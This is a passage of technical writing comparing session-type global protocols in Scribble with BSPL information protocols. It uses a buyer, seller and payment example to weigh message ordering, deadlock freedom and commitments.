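Payment and delivery both need the item, but neither needs a value that the other creates, so both become possible after the request.

A global type has to list either the payment or the shipment first. Writing both orders as alternatives fails, because B would choose one by paying first and S would choose the other by shipping first, and Scribble rejects a choice with two possible senders. Global types do let two messages swap order, but only if they involve four different roles.

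A session type theorist can reply that projection and the proof of deadlock freedom both depend on message order. Projection uses that order to derive each program's steps. The proof requires the rest of the conversation to have a first message, because the programs can always exchange that message next.

The fixed order also costs less than it seems to. Suppose the global type lists payment first. B can pay without waiting for S to read the payment, and asynchronous subtyping lets S ship before it reads the payment, so the two messages can still cross. The difference appears when an agent prefers to wait:

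| B after the request | S after the request | BSPL protocol | Global type with payment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | Waits for payment | Completes | Completes |
| Pays at once | Ships at once | Completes | Completes |
| Waits for goods | Ships at once | Completes | B fails its check |
| Waits for goods | Waits for payment | Both wait forever | B fails its check |

The third row shows the advantage of the information protocol, where B can inspect the goods before paying and the protocol's designer didn't have to decide this in advance. The same freedom allows the deadlock in the last row. It is the same deadlock as when the buyer chose "ship first" and the seller "pay first", except that here both agents follow the same protocol. Both comply with the BSPL protocol because it permits messages without requiring any. A liveness check like Langshaw's would not detect the deadlock,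 since each agent still has an action available.

The session type prevents this deadlock by excluding buyers that wait. An owner who refuses to pay first must reject the protocol or negotiate another one, but learns this before the session starts.

Chopra and colleagues argue that a protocol should not prevent an agent from acting on information it already has. They object that session-typed programs leave early messages unread in a queue, as when the goods arrive before B has paid. In their stronger example, a buyer sends a seller its acceptance and then tells a bank to pay, and the money arrives before the acceptance. A seller written in Scribble ignores the money until it has read the acceptance, while a BSPL seller can use the information at once. They add that ordered delivery requires storage that some small devices lack.

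Hou and colleagues' safety theorem covers agents that take part in two protocols at once, though their deadlock theorem doesn't. Chopra and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that Scribble doesn't allow such agents because each local protocol mentions only its own messages. They acknowledge that session types may do better in a comparison of what each approach can verify, and that Scribble has implementations in popular languages such as Java and Python.

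*Ozone* (2024) studies choreographies whose participants may carry out some steps out of order. This can improve performance but can also introduce new kinds of bugs, and the formal model needs extra rules to define which programs are well formed.

Singh and Chopra's school treats who must act as a separate question and uses commitments to answer it. In one example, "accept" commits the buyer to pay within three days of delivery if the seller delivers within three days. This alone doesn't resolve the last row of the table, because the buyer doesn't have to pay before receiving anything. The seller would need a commitment of its own, such as to deliver within three days of the acceptance. If both then waited, the seller would be in breach after three days, and the record of messages would show it. Whether the seller actually ships would still depend on the consequences of a breach for its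 owner.
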